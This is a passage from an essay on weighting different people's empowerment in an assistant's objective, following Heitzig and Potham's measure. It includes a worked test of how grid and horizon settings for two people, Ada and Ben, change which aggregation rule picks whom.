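With whole paths and horizons of 10 steps for Ada and 5 for Ben, this gives her half his weight. If the assistant later looks 20 steps ahead for her, her weight has to fall to a quarter of his, so the assistant should recalculate the weights whenever it changes a model. This weighting works for a rule that adds up bits, but not for $P$.

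The weights still depend on the reference change. In the joystick example, Ada and Ben get equal weights if the reference is the second room, but Ada gets a third of Ben's weight if it is the steadier joystick. Ada and Ben have a better claim than a designer to choose the reference, because they know which change matters in their lives.

Deciding who has a say is harder. A hospital robot affects patients in the corridor who never agreed to anything, and some of them may be unable to take part in the decision. A majority could also vote itself more help. And people can only argue about choices they know exist. Heitzig and Potham, for example, list six "normative parameters" in their measure, including $\xi$ and the discount factors, but they leave out how finely goals are divided, which can change a person's weight as much as any of the six.

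### Testing how far the settings change the choice

Heitzig and Potham ask for research on how their formulas and parameters affect behaviour. A similar test for the settings of individual people could go as follows:

1. The testers write down every setting for each person, with the range of values that somebody affected is prepared to defend.
2. They collect a fixed set of decisions. These should include decisions that give people new abilities, because comparing present figures alone would miss the effect of the handrails.
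3. They work out the assistant's choice in each decision under each combination of settings, varying one person's settings while another's stay the same.
4. They count how often the choice changes and record who gains when it does.

The two jobs in the cluttered rooms can serve as a small test. For each person, the grid can have one-metre or half-metre squares, and the assistant can count whole paths over one step or three. That gives four models for Ada and four for Ben, or 16 combinations.

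| Rule | Ada gets the job | Ben gets the job | Tie | When both have the same settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4 | 12 | 0 | Always Ben |
| Worst-off first | 11 | 5 | 0 | Always Ada |
| Product | 4 | 8 | 4 | Ben or a tie |
| $P$ with $\xi=1$ | 11 | 5 | 0 | Always Ada |

Under the sum, the worst-off rule and $P$, the choice changes only when Ada and Ben have different settings, so a shared model would make each rule's choice stable here. The sum would still favor Ben, while the other two would favor Ada. Testing settings cannot resolve that difference, because the rules reflect different ideas of what is fair.

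An assistant could act on its own when its choice is the same under every combination of people's models, and ask the people involved about the rest. The number of combinations grows quickly, since ten people with four models each have more than a million. Testers would have to sample them, or vary one person's model at a time and miss some changes that appear only when two people's models vary together. They can also test only the things they think to include. If they leave out Ben's paper notebook, he will appear to lose nothing under any combination when the assistant tidies it away.
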